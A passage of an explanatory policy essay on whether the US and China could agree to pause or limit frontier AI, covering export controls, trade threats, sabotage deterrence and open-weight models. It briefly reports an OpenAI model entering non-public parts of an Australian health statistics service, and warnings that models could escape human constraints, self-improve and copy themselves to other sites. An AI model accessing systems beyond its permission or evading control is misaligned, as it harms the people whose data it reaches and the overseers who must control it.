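Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), although in Shenzhen he acknowledged that it had harmful elements. In the game-theory models, one optimistic country is enough to start a race that a more worried rival then has to join. Judging by the two presidents' statements, the optimistic country may be the United States, although people who make the race argument usually assume that China would refuse a pause.

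A limit that Trump accepted might not last. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it, and Chinese negotiators know that Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### What Chinese officials have offered

Xi's public position sounds more favourable to restraint, but he has not said that China would accept a limit on its best models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in July he called for shared rules and technical standards for AI, which a government can support without accepting such a limit. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that the leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse"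 of AI. That phrase describes people using AI for harm, which governments can fight without slowing AI development.

An essay published in November by *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further than either man, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay is good evidence that such fears are respectable in Beijing, but it isn't a policy and doesn't commit China to a pause.

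China's proposed export controls are closer to policy. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that companies would need permission to export, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft would give officials more knowledge of what Chinese developers have and more power over what they do with it. Any government would need both to enforce a pause. However, the draft covers only exports and would not limit what companies may build.

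Chinese commentators are more hostile. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought the United States had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. They expected the United States to tighten its restrictions, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Anyone who believes this will see a proposal to slow down as another form of containment. State media often reflect official thinking, but they do not conduct negotiations, and Xi agreed to the dialogue two months later.

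Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information. The governments might realistically take either step next, but neither would stop a race.

### Talks alongside export controls

Amodei wants democracies to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to chips. The restrictions protect the American lead, which he thinks provides the time to make AI safe. They might also persuade China to negotiate, since it would have reason to call off the race if it expected to lose.

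The main objection is that the United States would concede nothing by freezing its lead. If both countries stopped training today, the United States would keep better models and several times as much compute, and China would have promised not to catch up. Whether China would lose by this depends on what would have happened without a freeze. If the American lead would have grown, as Parrack's estimates of research speed imply, a freeze keeps China from falling further behind. But measurements in 2026 show no such growth. If the gap is stable, China gains only the safety benefits of a pause. If the gap is closing, China gains those benefits but gives up its chance to draw level. Commentators who think China is winning will reject the offer regardless of American economists' estimates.

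A ceiling on capability could be more attractive to China than a freeze. If the two countries agreed not to train any model more capable than the best American one, a Chinese company eight months behind could keep working until it caught up. The United States would lose its lead in models but keep most of its lead in compute, so it could still run many more copies. Giving up the lead in models would be a real concession, and Bessent says the United States must not make it. Japan accepted an unequal limit on battleships in 1922 but gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

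### Threatening trade restrictions

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions that would hold China back ("throttling") to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

A threat works by making the alternative to a deal worse. Suppose a joint pause is worth *F* to China and continuing the race is worth *R*. New restrictions would reduce the value of racing by *t*, and lifting existing ones as a reward for compliance would add *s* to the value of the pause. China should accept if

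*F* + *s* > *R* − *t*.

If *F* is 35 and *R* is 50, a threat worth 10 is not enough by itself, because it only lowers *R* to 40. Adding relief worth 8 raises *F* to 43, so China accepts the pause. The threat and the reward therefore work better together. The most valuable reward would be advanced chips, but they would also help China break the agreement faster.

Only new restrictions count towards *t*, and the United States has already imposed many of the ones that would hurt most. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to chips in overseas data centres. It could have held this measure back as a threat. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy, so a threat to stop selling them might achieve little.

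The bigger problem is that China can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks the two countries agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. That December, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of trade disruption was reshaping American chip controls. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A serious threat of throttling could end the truce, and Chinese officials have seen the United States back down before.

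A deal that rests on a threat also lasts only as long as the threat does. If China learned to make good chips and the harm from new restrictions fell from 10 to 2, racing would be worth 48 and China would do better to leave the deal. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If he is right, a threat might support an agreement for several years, about as long as inspectors could plausibly verify a pause.

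### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They argue that a state would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving the rival control over everyone else. It could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks, move on to open ones against power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state knows this, the threat should deter them all from attempting such a project. The three men call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the great powers.

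Unlike Salib's plan, this one doesn't require China to accept second place, because China could sabotage American projects too. It also relies less on inspectors. Katzke and Futerman describe such sabotage as a danger of racing, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors see the fear of it as a reason not to race.

The threat of sabotage is weakest when a rival's progress is hard to judge. A state gains by attacking if *πσD* is greater than *C*, where *π* is the chance that the rival's project would succeed, *σ* the chance that sabotage would stop it, *D* the loss from being dominated and *C* the expected loss from attacking, including the risk of war. If *π* is 0.3 and *σ* is 0.5, *D* has to be about 7 times *C*. If the rival hides its progress so that *π* appears to be 0.05, *D* has to be 40 times *C*. A state is therefore likely to wait until the danger is obvious. If AI has begun to improve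 itself by then, the attack may come too late, and the rival may already have copied the model to other sites.

Nuclear deterrence had a clearer trigger, because each side could recognise a nuclear attack. Nobody can say which training run would lead to domination, so a nervous government might bomb a harmless one. In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, the losing side launched an attack in quite a few games. These attacks make the threat believable, but each one also meant that deterrence had failed.

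The threat of sabotage and a negotiated limit could support each other. Inspections that showed a project was harmless would lower *π* and make a mistaken attack less likely. The threat of sabotage would make states less tempted to breach the limit in secret. Deterrence alone does little to prevent the loss of control that worries people who want a pause, because two states advancing at the same speed would have no reason to attack each other but could both still lose control of what they built.

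### Third countries and open-weight models

RAND estimated in 2025 that the United States and China together had 89% of the world's compute, so a deal between them would cover most of it. But all other countries combined had almost as much compute as China, and companies could move more abroad to escape a limit. France did not join the nuclear test moratorium and tested its first bomb while it was in effect.

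The United States is better able than China to persuade other countries to join, because most of them depend on chips that American companies design. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using access to chips as leverage for deals with countries that side firmly with neither power, and taking a tougher approach to smuggling. China also has influence, including through the AI partnerships it announced in July with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. If each government made its partners' access to chips or models depend on compliance, few countries could train a frontier model without permission from one of the two. Many countries would resent this arrangement, and it would be hard to reconcile with Kratsios's opposition to a "globalist scheme of control", since two governments would be deciding what everyone else may build.

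The incident channel has the same limitation. In June, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, according to EconoTimes. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia.

Open-weight models are harder to control than data centres because nobody can recall a model after publishing it. A pause in training would leave every published model in circulation, and people could keep adapting them to new tasks, including harmful ones. If the pause still allowed publication and Chinese developers released everything they had already trained, users anywhere could soon have models only a few months behind the best closed ones, and the gap would no longer grow.

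An agreement could therefore cover publication as well as training. China would have to concede more, because its companies use open models to win users abroad, and the United States would get something in return for lifting some chip restrictions. For now, the Chinese export-control draft favors open release. It exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. But because the draft covers such exports, officials could later tighten its rules rather than create a new system.

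### How much public statements reveal

Negotiators have reasons not to reveal in public what they would accept. American negotiators at the Washington naval conference knew how far Japan would retreat from its public demand only because they were reading its telegrams. Today's officials also speak to voters and investors. Bessent has to reassure Americans that they will not lose their lead by talking with China, and Xi gains support in poorer countries by calling for shared rules while Trump rejects them.

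Actions are better evidence, but they don't settle the matter either. The new American chip restrictions and China's push for self-sufficiency are what one would expect if both governments had decided to race, but also if they were in an assurance game and didn't trust each other. No one has yet made a credible offer, and until someone does, a government that would never accept a limit will behave like one that merely doubts its rival.

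Some steps would be stronger evidence of sincerity because an insincere government would be reluctant to take them. A government could use the channel to report an incident that outsiders had not discovered, which would embarrass it and perhaps reveal a weakness. It could also let foreign engineers test monitoring equipment in one of its data centres. A smaller test comes in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. They could define which incidents to report and name the officials who will answer the channel without slowing any training runs. If they can't agree on that, a joint limit is probably a long way off.
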